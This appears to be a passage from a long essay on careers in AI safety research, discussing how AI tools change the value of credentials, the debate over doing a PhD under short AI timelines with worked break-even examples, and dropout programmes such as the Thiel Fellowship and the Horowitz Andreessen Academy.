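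New laws may make experienced people even scarcer. Illinois passed a law in July that requires outside auditors to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills for this work and that training more people may take longer than many expect. Auditing firms will probably start by hiring from labs and non-profits, which would leave those employers with even fewer supervisors. The firms might later need juniors for routine checks, as accounting firms do.

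Madeleine L (2026), in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, collected advice for newcomers, mostly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford in September. The advice amounted to "Do things. Ideally with other people", because other people help a beginner revise mistaken views quickly. They can also vouch for the beginner later.

### Two predictions about AI and credentials

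AI tools could make degrees matter less. Someone who taught themselves to program can now use a coding agent to build an evaluation or run experiments that once took a trained team, then publish the results. Employers who can judge that work directly have less need to rely on a degree as a predictor of ability. Interviews that allow coding agents, like those of DeepMind's safety team, also test a skill that few degrees have taught so far.

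The opposite prediction is that degrees and references will matter more. If an agent did most of the work on a polished project, employers learn little from it about the person who posted it. AI improves everyone's portfolio and take-home test, as Hume found when Claude beat most of his candidates. Employers would then rely on things an applicant can't get from a model, such as a degree, a reference or a supervised test.

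The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs. Applicants send a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job matched what the employer wanted. Before tools like ChatGPT spread, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. A better match was also a sign of effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After AI writing tools spread, employers gave much less weight to how well a proposal matched, and a good match no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

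Galdin and Silbert then built a version of Spence's model from the earlier data and removed the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These are estimates for a market where written proposals carry no information and everything else is unchanged, not measurements of what happened on the site.

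*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers more than five million applications in two job categories on Freelancer.com. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a tailored cover letter, and employers couldn't tell who had used it. Weaker writers improved the most. Access to the tool also seemed to raise an applicant's chance of hearing back by about 5 percent, though that result was fragile.

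But employers soon adjusted. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52 percent, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. People who wrote carefully lost much of the benefit because others had started using AI. The correlation between replies and an applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

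Both studies partly support the second prediction. Employers turned to work history, but neither study shows them turning to degrees. Cover letters are also much easier to fake than research, because an employer can rerun an experiment and question the applicant about it. The first prediction should therefore hold up better for work that someone takes the time to check, though that time again has to come from senior staff.

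Fortune (2026) reported that, in the wider job market, AI-written résumés had made many applications look alike, which led some recruiters of new graduates to fall back on the prestige of the university. Most firms recruited from about 30 of America's 4,000 colleges. Sending recruiters everywhere is also expensive, and many firms cared less about diversity than before, so AI may explain only a small part of the change.

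References will probably gain the most value because of AI, since a colleague who watched someone work knows how much of the work was theirs. A degree from a well-known university will probably help most at the first stage, when a recruiter has hundreds of similar CVs and a few minutes for each. That advantage may not last, because students can use AI for their coursework as easily as applicants can for a take-home test. A recent degree is therefore good evidence only if the university supervised enough of the assessment.

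AI also affects demand for newcomers. The employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did. An experienced engineer notices when a model has designed something badly, while a junior often accepts code that someone then has to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about research.

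This forecast may be too gloomy. An AI model can answer many of the questions a beginner would once have asked a supervisor, which should make beginners easier to train. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. When a reader asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought its main categories of researcher still made sense.

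### Credentials from other fields

Many mid-career professionals find that AI safety employers don't know how to evaluate their experience, even though those employers want experienced people. Employers can usually interpret a MATS fellowship or a LessWrong record, but not fifteen years in public health or product management. Some screening questions test whether applicants know the community's events and vocabulary. Some former government employees have been told that they would be too rigid. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

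Such accounts come mostly from people frustrated enough to share them. Employers have been disappointed too. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. An unfamiliar CV is a reason to test a candidate, but it may also lead a busy employer not to bother.

Even a PhD in a neighbouring subject may not be enough. *Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search* (Yong, 2026) describes applying for jobs in late 2025 as a fifth-year doctoral student in computer science at Brown University. Most of the interest came from teams working on multilingual models or on post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Yong put this down to having done little work on core safety topics, turned down the offers, put off graduating until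 2027 and joined the Astra Fellowship. Near the end of the fellowship, Yong applied again and had exciting offers within about a month. One case can't separate the effect of the fellowship from that of another year's research, but the doctorate was the same in both searches.

Some programmes now recruit experienced people directly. Anthropic (2026) opened a residency of six weeks to six months for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, with no machine learning background required. It said that as models improve, the most important skill in AI research is increasingly to "frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing". Residents earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, compared with about $200,000 for Anthropic's ordinary fellows. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) also lists a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Governance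 may have even more use for outsiders, since the employers MATS interviewed said many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works.

Formal requirements have mostly stayed the same or become looser. DeepMind has relaxed its PhD requirement, and MATS still welcomes researchers with no machine-learning experience. Most programmes on the cleverhack map say they don't require a PhD, though the map only includes programmes that are open to outsiders. But employers seem to ask for more experience than they used to, especially in AI safety itself. Someone without a degree is therefore more likely to lose out to an applicant who has already done the job than to be ruled out by a formal requirement.

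One recent advert, for Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, does ask for a PhD, finished or in progress, in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, "or equivalent research experience". The fellows work on questions that have no single checkable answer, and earn $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. No short test shows whether someone is a good philosopher, whereas a two-hour coding test can show whether someone can program. By Kaymak's reasoning, an employer would therefore be expected to rely on a degree when hiring for this kind of work.

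## The debate over doing a PhD

Few AI safety employers outside government and universities still require a doctorate, so a newcomer with an offer from a doctoral programme can choose whether to spend the next four to six years as a student or in a job. The debate is mostly about which is better training for a researcher.

### Learning to lead research

Both sides of the debate recommend reading Adam Gleave's case for doing a PhD. Gleave, an AI safety researcher who enjoyed his own PhD, argues that the field is short of research leads, who decide what a team should work on, and that a PhD trains them better than a junior engineering job does.

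Gleave's main argument for a PhD is that students get faster feedback on their ideas. Testing a research idea can take six months, so someone working alone learns about twice a year whether their ideas were any good. An experienced supervisor can often spot a dead end in one conversation, so a student who brings a new idea to each weekly meeting gets about 26 judgments, with the reasoning behind them, in the time the lone researcher gets one. Other professors, postdocs and senior students add their opinions. Eventually the student starts to disagree with the supervisor for good reasons, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead.

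A PhD also gives people several years of funding and unusual freedom. Three to five years is long enough to try two or more ambitious ideas. A research engineer at a lab mostly carries out a manager's ideas, and the safety non-profits often have fixed agendas and junior staff with little mentoring experience.

Gleave doesn't recommend a PhD to most people in AI safety. Someone who wants to be an excellent engineer will learn faster on a strong team, and a doctorate is of little use in communications or operations. He also sees merit in working as an engineer for a year or two before a PhD, if the job leads to publications and a strong reference.

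The track record is the weakest part of the argument for doing a PhD. The vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but this may be ability bias again, since people who get into good doctoral programmes might have become leads anyway. Gleave conceded that admissions might be "doing a lot of work". Employers also helped create the record, as DeepMind did by hiring almost only PhDs as research scientists. A fair test would compare people who accepted a doctoral place with similar people who turned one down for a research job, but nobody seems to have done this.

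### Feedback and mentors

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a technical AI safety researcher who quit a PhD in Germany, makes the opposite claim about feedback. The researcher argues that projects last months or years, and that students learn only long afterwards whether their work was published or used. Students often work alone, see their supervisor perhaps once a week, and may find that the supervisor isn't an expert in their topic. Companies and non-profits usually offer more frequent check-ins and a team to learn from.

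Both sides agree that fast feedback matters most. They also roughly agree on how much of it a student gets. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour every other week, which a weekly meeting would provide. Neel Nanda meets his MATS scholars in pairs for an hour and a half a week and finds that this works. So the two sides disagree about how good the conversation is. A weekly hour helps a great deal if the supervisor knows the topic, but it may do almost nothing if the supervisor is a distracted professor.

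One commenter on Gleave's argument said that many PhDs teach poor methods, obscure writing and possessiveness about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation for students who couldn't find an honest and careful supervisor. Gleave accepted much of the criticism but not the conclusion. In his experience, even without a brilliant supervisor, a PhD teaches habits such as comparing a method against a simple baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points and reporting how uncertain the result is. He often found these habits missing from the work of AI safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring.

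A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology estimated that PhD students spend under one percent of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. The commenter had also watched stressed supervisors do great damage to students.

Others argued about whether people could find mentors outside universities. An academic-minded commenter praised MATS but called it tiny, and thought only universities could train good researchers in large numbers over the next few years. A critic offered to bet that industry labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities. The critic has probably been right about the labs' demand for researchers, because many academics who would supervise safety PhDs have been leaving for industry. But the labs mostly hire people who can already do research, and their senior staff have little time for beginners. Fellowships provide a mentor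 for three to five months, compared with years in a PhD.

Nanda has no PhD and thinks his career would have gone much worse with one. He admits that this biases him, but his advice is fairly balanced. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that the individual supervisor or manager usually matters more than whether the job is in academia or industry. He warned that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy and good researchers aren't necessarily patient teachers. He had also heard of supervisors who delay their students' graduation to keep their labour. Applicants can learn a lot by privately asking a supervisor's current students how much time they get and what they would change.

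### Distance from the labs

The former student's other main complaint is that most academic papers change nothing. A safety researcher usually wants a frontier lab to adopt a method or a government to act on a finding. Someone at a company hears immediately which problems are urgent and can apply a solution. An academic may spend years on a problem that no one at a lab has, and their colleagues tend to ask first whether a project will be publishable.

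Fundamental research is an exception, since nobody expects to apply it straight away. Students can narrow the gap with internships, workshops and time at a research hub in Berkeley or London. Gleave agrees with the critics that a PhD alone does little to teach people whether a result matters for safety, and he advises students to learn that from people in the field. The gap matters less for someone whose supervisor works on safety.

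Lack of computing power is harder to solve. Universities can rarely train large models, and academics can't look inside the most advanced closed ones. Replying to a reader of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, its author called this a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, with around seven billion parameters, but must then persuade someone with a bigger budget to try it at scale. Interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, building benchmarks and theory all need less computing power, and running a large model or adjusting it slightly is fairly cheap. Even so, the author regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, and these don't appear in publication lists.

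The former student pointed out that if one safety enthusiast turns down a job at a safety organisation, the organisation will hire another. A doctoral place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, so taking it can increase the number of safety researchers. MATS's waiting list suggests that many fellows and junior hires could be replaced by someone similar.

### Mental health

Many people who avoid PhDs do so for personal reasons and have no view on whether the degree produces good researchers. One commenter told Gleave that an "impact-maximizer" might do a PhD, but that someone committed to not being depressed should do something else. The commenter was worried by how often doctoral students advise others against doing one.

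Doctoral students work on hard problems with little structure and may wait months for any good news. Reviewers may reject a paper for bad reasons, or another group may publish the same result first. The former German student was unhappy and unproductive, saw the same in others, and thinks that PhDs can harm mental health on average.

People in this debate cite evidence with more confidence than it supports. The former student refers to studies without naming any. Nanda, relying on a blog post, told 80,000 Hours that the public health burden of PhDs is famously "worse than that of STDs". Even if that is correct, the total burden depends on how many people do PhDs and how long they take, so it doesn't tell an applicant their own risk. A high rate of depression among PhD students also doesn't show that the PhD caused it, because anxious and self-critical people may be more likely to enrol. A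 good study would follow people from before they start a PhD and compare them with similar graduates who took jobs.

Gleave accepts that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but his impression is that independent researchers and the staff of some alignment non-profits may do as badly. He thinks much of the misery comes from open-ended research, where people get little feedback and tie their self-worth to results. If so, a research lead who skips the PhD will face some of it later. Structured jobs in well-managed organisations are often better, which is a reason for someone at high risk of poor mental health to prefer an engineering team.

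A commenter on *What's the causal effect of a PhD* argued that people can learn most of the same skills elsewhere "with less suffering", so they should apply for research jobs in industry and do a PhD only if they have a strong reason. That advice is sound for anyone who can get such a job, but fewer people can now that the bar for newcomers has risen.

### Applying is cheap and leaving is allowed

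Bilal Chughtai's *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, addresses people without firm plans, many of whom had just finished a programme such as MATS. Chughtai argued that they should apply to doctoral programmes even if they doubted they would go, because applying takes little effort and an offer would give them another option nearly a year later. He had applied while unsure, received a few good offers, and become keener on a PhD over the following year. He thought a PhD was usually better than independent research because it offers similar freedom with steadier funding, colleagues and an adviser.

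By one estimate, applying to PhD programs takes at least a few days, or up to a few weeks for careful applications to many universities, plus about $80 in fees for each. One person asked two AI models how long a single application would take and got estimates of between 37 and 59 hours. Others called those figures wildly high, and one had received an offer after two weeks of preparation. The slowest part is collecting recommendation letters from the applicant's past research supervisors. Each application after the first takes little extra effort.

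Applying for a PhD takes little effort only for someone who already has the research record to support it. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine-learning programme takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Some people spend a year or two as research assistants to build that record. A commenter put the acceptance rate of Britain's specialised doctoral centres in AI at about 10 percent, which is higher than MATS's rate but still too low for applicants to count on getting in.

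Chughtai's second argument is that although a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, a student can leave when a better opportunity comes up. Nanda goes further and thinks people are wrong to feel they must finish, because if the purpose is to learn, graduation is an arbitrary time to stop. He recommends that students look seriously at their other options at least every six months, and notes that they can often take a year's leave and come back. He persuaded Josh Engels, a doctoral student in interpretability, to leave a few years early and join his team at DeepMind.

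Nanda gained a colleague from that decision, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Engels already had excellent work to show, and DeepMind didn't require the degree. A student who leaves after one year without papers or a job offer is in a weaker position. Chughtai cautioned that leaving may upset an adviser and make academics warier of taking on safety-minded students.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit theirs. Before starting, they committed to reconsidering the PhD at a later point, which they found helpful. When the time came, they no longer believed in the work's impact and left. They think many more people should quit, and that most who stay too long do so because quitting feels like failure.

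Leaving a PhD early also has a bigger downside than it seems if the person later needs the degree. A lab may not care about it, but a university hiring a professor will.

### How much should timelines matter?

Gleave thought it took about five years to become a research lead, so a PhD looked unattractive to anyone who expected transformative AI within that time. Someone who expected it in ten years would still have about five years to lead research after graduating.

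A commenter objected that "within ten years" doesn't mean "in ten years", so someone who gives even odds of AI arriving by then must allow for it arriving next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD that made someone's research three times as good could be worth doing even if it halved the time they had left for research.

In early 2023 Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a forecast from the site Metaculus to work out when a PhD is worth the delay. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, was July 2027, with a 41 percent chance that it was more than six years away. Lawsen excluded the forecast's 9 percent chance that AGI had already arrived, which raised the 41 percent to 45 percent (41 out of 91). Assuming a PhD delays a person's work by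 six years and work done after AGI arrives is worthless, the PhD is worth doing if it slightly more than doubles the person's impact.

Lawsen thought both assumptions were too harsh. Doctoral students do research, some of it important, and the first years of any career involve a lot of learning. He also thought such forecasts were unreliable, so people should spread their expectations over a wider range of dates. He concluded that how well a person suits a particular PhD matters much more than when AI arrives. 80,000 Hours took the same view in its guide to technical research, and added that a student who learns that time is short can drop out fairly easily.

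One critic thought this was too lenient. Forecasts of when AI would arrive had moved earlier, the critic argued, so the ideal number of people doing PhDs had probably fallen, and each applicant should need a better fit than before to justify one. Lawsen doubted that anyone could sensibly decide what share of the community should do each kind of work. But he conceded that if AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current models, which are harder to study at a university.

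### A break-even example

A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a newcomer who takes a job produces one unit of useful research a year, while a doctoral student produces half a unit a year for five years and then, as a better researcher, 1.5 units a year. The student is 2.5 units behind after five years, then catches up by half a unit a year and draws level ten years after starting.

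Now suppose that useful human research will end after either three years or fifteen, with equal chance. The average is nine years, which is less than ten and seems to favour the job. But the averages of the outcomes favour the PhD:

| Useful research ends after | Direct work | PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 1.5 |
| 15 years | 15 | 2.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 17.5 |
| Average | 9 | 9.5 |

The average date is misleading because the student can lose at most 2.5 units, while their possible gain has no limit. They lose the full 2.5 if useful work ends on the day they graduate. Each year that it continues past the tenth adds half a unit to their lead.

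The PhD's advantage here is small, and modest changes to the numbers reverse it. If the chance of the three-year outcome rises above 62.5 percent, direct work wins. It also wins if the longer outcome is less than 13 years. With the original two dates and equal odds, changing one other input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Break-even | Direct work, average | PhD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
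| None | 10 years | 9 | 9.5 |
| Thesis on safety: 0.8 units a year as a student | 7 years | 9 | 10.7 |
| Thesis on something unrelated: 0 units a year | 15 years | 9 | 7.5 |
| PhD takes four years | 8 years | 9 | 10 |
| Graduate produces 2 units a year | 7.5 years | 9 | 12 |
| Graduate produces 1.25 units a year | 15 years | 9 | 8.25 |
| Worker without a PhD reaches 1.25 units after five years | 15 years | 10.25 | 9.5 |

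The thesis topic matters a great deal, which supports the commenters who thought a PhD in an unrelated subject was mostly a waste for someone worried about AI. Advocates of PhDs most often forget the last row, even though people in jobs improve too.

If someone without a PhD produces 1 unit of output a year, a PhD student *s* and a graduate *r*, a five-year PhD breaks even 5(*r* − *s*)/(*r* − 1) years after it starts. With *s* at 0.5, that takes 7.5 years for someone whose output would double, and 30 years for someone whose output would rise by only a tenth. Lawsen is therefore right that fit varies enough to outweigh most disagreements about timelines. The critic is right too, since with a shorter horizon, a PhD has to raise anyone's output by more to break even.

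The option to leave a PhD early also changes the calculation. Suppose everyone learns after one year which outcome is coming. A student who learns that only two years remain leaves for a job and produces 2.5 units instead of 1.5, which raises the PhD's average to 10. But someone who started in a job can switch too. If they learn that fourteen years remain, they can start a PhD and produce 17 units in all, which also brings their average to 10 and makes the two starting choices equally good.

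Switching into or out of a PhD isn't so easy in practice. Someone who decides on a PhD in January usually can't start until the autumn of the following year, and someone who leaves one may not find a job. Which option is easier to leave depends on the person, and an applicant with a standing job offer has more reason to try the PhD first.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* proposes a quicker method. People estimate how likely AI is to match humans by 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate how much each plan would help. They then multiply each date's probability by how much its plan would help, and follow the plan with the highest result. The aim is to stop people rushing into projects that would help only if AI matches humans soon, and for which they may not yet have the skills.

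Taken literally, this method can give the wrong answer, because a plan made for one future also has effects in the others. If the three-year outcome in the example has an 80 percent chance, the best plan for three years is the job, which scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The best plan for fifteen years is the PhD, which scores 0.2 × 17.5 = 3.5, so the method chooses the PhD. But the job is better when both futures are counted for both plans, averaging 5.4 units to the PhD's 4.7.

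One commenter objected that people overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute, since a few had done useful work within their first year. Another noted that a person who acts as if one date were certain has no reason to look for evidence about other dates.

### What the 2026 forecasts change

Forecasts have shortened a lot since Lawsen wrote. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A student who applies this month would start around September 2027 and finish in 2031 at the earliest, so on that forecast AI would have overtaken human researchers before the PhD began.

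Careers advice has shifted as AI forecasts have changed. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues that AI research could be automated within a few years. Qureshi, who wrote the summary, describes three scenarios for when AI will outperform people at most tasks, from a couple of years away to a few decades, and a plan for moving into AI safety within months. In that plan, people first work out whether operations, communications and policy, or technical research suits them best, then ask people at target organisations what to do in the next three months, apply widely and build a portfolio project. But Todd doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. The episode contrasts a recent graduate with a senior government official, who has far more influence to use now.

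The break-even example can take three scenarios as easily as two. Suppose useful human research ends after 2, 7 or 25 years. Compared with direct work, the PhD then loses 1 unit, loses 1.5 units or gains 7.5 units:

| Chance of 2, 7 and 25 years | PhD compared with direct work |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | +1.7 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | +0.55 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.3 |

The example slightly favours the PhD even for someone who gives an 80 percent chance to the two shorter scenarios, because the 25-year scenario is so long. This is a reason to doubt the example as well as one's timelines. The example counts a unit of research in 2050 as worth the same as one today, but AI safety is likely to have many more researchers by then, so one more will probably matter less. If research in the 25-year scenario is worth half as much, the middle row falls from +0.55 to −0.2, which favours direct work.

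Adjusting in that direction is common but contested. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, on a very short timeline the safety community couldn't spend most of its money before AI automated AI research, and it would have little time to use AI systems for safety work before they became far more capable than people. A year of a junior researcher's time might not achieve much in that world either.

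People may also still have useful work once AI systems can do research, because someone may need to check what those systems produce and decide what they should work on. A deliberate slowdown in AI development, which lab leaders have called for, would also give human researchers more time.

AI may also change how much a PhD improves someone's work, though it isn't clear in which direction. The people MATS interviewed expected employers to come to want research judgement more than routine technical skill. If that happens, a PhD could become more useful, because Gleave thinks it teaches that judgement. But a junior employee with strong coding agents can now try ideas much faster and get the practice that used to take a doctorate.

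On balance, the 2026 forecasts have weakened the case for a five-year PhD for people who could do useful safety work now, but much less for those whose alternative is unfunded independent research or a year of rejected applications. In the example, someone in the second group might produce 0.5 units a year through direct work instead of 1, so the PhD would match that output from the start and overtake it after graduation, whatever the timeline.

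### Who still benefits from a PhD

Aspiring professors need a PhD, and some government and EU posts require at least a degree. In AI governance, a doctorate can add credibility with officials who can't judge the research themselves. It can also be worth having for theoretical work, where PhDs in mathematics or computer science are common and there are few junior jobs.

A commenter on Chughtai's post said that a funded PhD in the United States can be one of the easiest ways for foreigners to get long-term permission to work there. It wouldn't help someone like Sam, who would normally need a bachelor's degree first.

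The broadest group is people who want to set research agendas and have a good supervisor willing to let them work on safety. Nanda agrees that PhDs are often better than industry jobs for this, since nobody can really stop a student from pursuing an unfashionable idea. Students lose that freedom if a professor hires them for a project already defined by a grant, as often happens in Germany and elsewhere, so applicants should ask about this before accepting an offer.

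An engineer who wants to stay an engineer gains little from a PhD and would earn far less during it. A weak programme is also a poor choice for someone who wants to lead research. Even Gleave thinks a machine-learning engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

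## The Silicon Valley precedent for leaving university

Unlike most people who leave a PhD, undergraduates who drop out have no degree, and most employers would take that as a bad sign. The technology industry has long been more forgiving, partly because some of its most famous founders left university early. Some students now cite these founders as a precedent for leaving university to work on AI safety, though the precedent is weaker than it looks even for people who want to start companies.

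### The founder stories

Bill Gates started Microsoft at 19, Steve Jobs started Apple at 21 and Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at 19. All three dropped out of college, as did the founders of Dell, Uber and Oracle, according to Newsweek (2017).

The same article put the number of American college dropouts at 30 million. Even if 300 of them had founded billion-dollar companies, that would be one in 100,000. Stories about successful dropouts leave out how many people dropped out in total, just as the careers of AI safety researchers without degrees don't show how many people tried that route.

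Successful founders are also older than the stories suggest. NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything* summarises a study of more than 2.7 million Americans who founded companies that went on to hire someone. Their average age was 42. The published version, *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020), puts the average at 45 for the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies and reports similar averages in high-technology sectors and start-up hubs. Founders who had already worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed.

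We can't tell from a founder's age whether they finished a degree, since a 45-year-old may have dropped out at 20 and worked in the industry ever since. Good figures for the share of successful founders with degrees are hard to find. Newsweek cited a Harvard Business Review study in which the typical New York technology founder was a graduate who had spent nearly a decade at an established company. The entrepreneur and academic Vivek Wadhwa has said that dropouts' start-ups often do worse than graduates', according to VnExpress' *From $200,000 grants to $100B startups*. Both suggest that graduates are the norm, but neither gives a percentage.

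### The Thiel Fellowship

The Thiel Fellowship is the best-known attempt to turn dropout stories into an institution. EdSurge's *How a Billionaire’s Fellowship Spread Skepticism About College’s Value* (2023) recounts that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, had criticised universities since he was a student at Stanford and looked into starting his own. Instead, he and a few colleagues came up with the fellowship on a flight to San Francisco in 2010, and he announced it on stage the next day. *Permission to Think For Yourself* (Martins, 2026) reports that they called it "the anti-Rhodes scholarship".

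Stanford GSB's *The Thiel Foundation* describes the original Thiel Fellowship grant as $100,000 over two years to delay or leave college and work on a project. At first, only people under 20 could apply. The grant is now $250,000. An older version of the fellowship's *FAQ*, from when the grant was $200,000, required applicants to be 22 or younger and have no degree. Students had to drop out to accept, and the fellowship took no share in their companies.

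Newsweek reported that the Thiel Fellowship received about 6,000 applications in one year for at most 30 places, an acceptance rate of about 0.5 percent, compared with 4 to 7 percent at MATS. Most of the latest fellows had come through Thiel's contacts in the Bay Area rather than the applicant pool, so an applicant without those contacts had less than a one in 400 chance. About three quarters of the applications came from students at universities like Yale, Harvard, MIT and Stanford. A student who leaves Yale can still tell investors they were admitted, and admission is a large part of what a Yale degree signals.

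The published results vary a lot:

- In 2017 Newsweek counted 138 fellows, whose companies had created $2.5 billion in equity value. Twelve fellows had gone back to college. Of the 43 in the first two classes, 25 were still out of college and working on their own companies or projects, and six had joined established technology companies.
- By February 2024 there were 271 fellows, and about a quarter had returned to finish their degrees, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Peter Thiel Paid 271 Students to Drop Out*.
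- Fortune (2025) credited fellows with more than 11 "unicorns", start-ups worth at least $1 billion, with a combined value of over $100 billion.
- Sourcery's *How The Thiel Fellowship Created $750B+ In Value* gives a unicorn rate of 13.79 percent across 290 fellows, which works out at 40.

Sourcery's total includes $170 billion for Anthropic, nearly a quarter of the sum, because Chris Olah was a fellow in 2012. Olah helped found Anthropic with several colleagues about nine years later, after years at Google and OpenAI, so crediting the whole company to a $100,000 grant overstates the grant's role.

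Thiel concluded that the 75 percent of fellows who had not returned to college "didn't need a college degree". But some of them had only just started the fellowship, and others may have wanted a degree but found it too late or too awkward to go back.

None of these figures measures what the fellowship added. As with the MATS waiting list, a fair test would compare the 24 winners in the first class with the 56 finalists who missed out, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

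Leaving was also harder on the early fellows than they expected. Several in the first two classes reported problems with depression. Nick Cammarata, who was building an app with two other fellows, spent his days and most of his nights coding and realised that he wanted to be in college, making friends. The programme responded by helping fellows find group housing, running more seminars and dinners, and bringing in a psychologist, much of which a campus already provides. Thiel called the neglect of community the biggest mistake of the first year.

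### An endorsement to replace the degree

Olah stopped his studies at Toronto to attend the trial of an acquaintance whom police had wrongly accused of making bombs, and he won the fellowship afterwards. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said that the endorsement was worth more to him than the money, because the adults in his life "totally came around" once someone had given him $100,000. He could also tell them that he was free to return to university after two years.

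The Thiel Fellowship had become a strong signal, and Newsweek reported that it almost guaranteed a hearing from investors. Thiel worried at the time that it might become "just another monolithic credentialing system", and Martins suggests that it may now be the kind of credential it was created to fight. Fellowships in AI safety face the complaint that they too have become credentials.

The Thiel Fellowship is a poor model for someone who leaves university on their own, because employers and investors were impressed that a selective programme had picked the fellows, not that they had dropped out.

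Olah gets many emails asking whether to go to university and thinks nearly everyone who writes should. The exceptions are people who have already finished a large project of their own without being made to, and who can support themselves. Some of the fellows he saw thrive had completed a degree before they turned 20. Michael Gibson, one of the fellowship's early organisers, also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A fellowship that does not include college*) that the idea was "not to suggest that everyone should drop out".

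### Accelerators and a school for builders

Start-up accelerators offer young founders another way to get money and an endorsement. An accelerator invests in a young company, usually in return for a share of it, and gives the founders a few months of advice and introductions. Y Combinator, the most famous, typically takes a 7 percent share for $500,000, according to TechCrunch's *How to get into a16z's super-competitive Speedrun startup accelerator program*. Speedrun, run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), charges more. a16z also has an "alpha fellowship" for students, recent graduates and dropouts who haven't yet settled on an idea or a team.

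The newest programme, the Horowitz Andreessen Academy, is a one-year course in San Francisco for people who have just left high school or are in their first two years of college. Biyani (2026) announced it on 22 September 2026 in *Introducing the Horowitz Andreessen Academy*. It has no traditional grades, tests or homework. Students spend most of their time on "pursuits", projects they choose themselves. They also take courses lasting from two days to four weeks, taught by founders and executives, and do "co-ops", work placements at companies. According to the academy's website, students spend September to April in San Francisco, May abroad and June to August in a co-op. The first class starts in autumn 2027 and pays no tuition.

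Biyani named ten founding partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each will provide computing power, help design the curriculum or offer placements. More than 40 other companies will consider students for jobs.

Roytburg (2026), in *'We believe in college'*, reports that the Academy is a for-profit company with $42 million in backing. It is unaccredited and awards no degree. It guarantees neither a job nor a paid placement, and students find their own housing. Biyani told Roytburg that not all the founding partners would hire students, so the inclusion of Anthropic and OpenAI on the list doesn't guarantee work at either. From 2028 the Academy hopes to run a two-year programme at $60,000 to $90,000 a year, or $120,000 to $180,000 in total.

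| Programme | Who it is for | What it provides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel Fellowship | People who skip or leave college | $250,000 over two years | No share of the company |
| Y Combinator | Early start-ups | $500,000 | Typically 7% |
| a16z Speedrun | Early start-ups | $500,000, and the same again if they raise more money within 18 months | 10% for the first $500,000 |
| a16z alpha fellowship | Students, recent graduates and dropouts | Up to $250,000 plus credits | An investment, not a grant |
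| Horowitz Andreessen Academy, first class | School-leavers and early undergraduates | A free year, $50,000 in computing credits, $5,000 for travel | No tuition |

The Academy says it admits people based on what they have made, though it still asks for transcripts and test scores. Its featured applicants include one who built a robot arm from scratch and one who raised $100,000 for an enzyme-engineering start-up. Although the economist Bryan Caplan argues that college is mostly a credential, he told Roytburg that what works for 50 handpicked students won't work "even for the top 5,000". Thiel had reached a similar conclusion about his own programme and kept it small because he didn't think his staff were good at developing people who weren't ready.

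Andreessen Horowitz still looks for talent at universities. Its *College Talent Network* is for third- and fourth-year undergraduates, master's students and PhD students, and good grades are a plus.

### What an unfinished degree is worth

Most people who leave university look for ordinary jobs. Newsweek reported that Americans without degrees earned $23,900 a year on average, less than half of what graduates earned. The figure is old, and it combines people who left after three years with people who never went.

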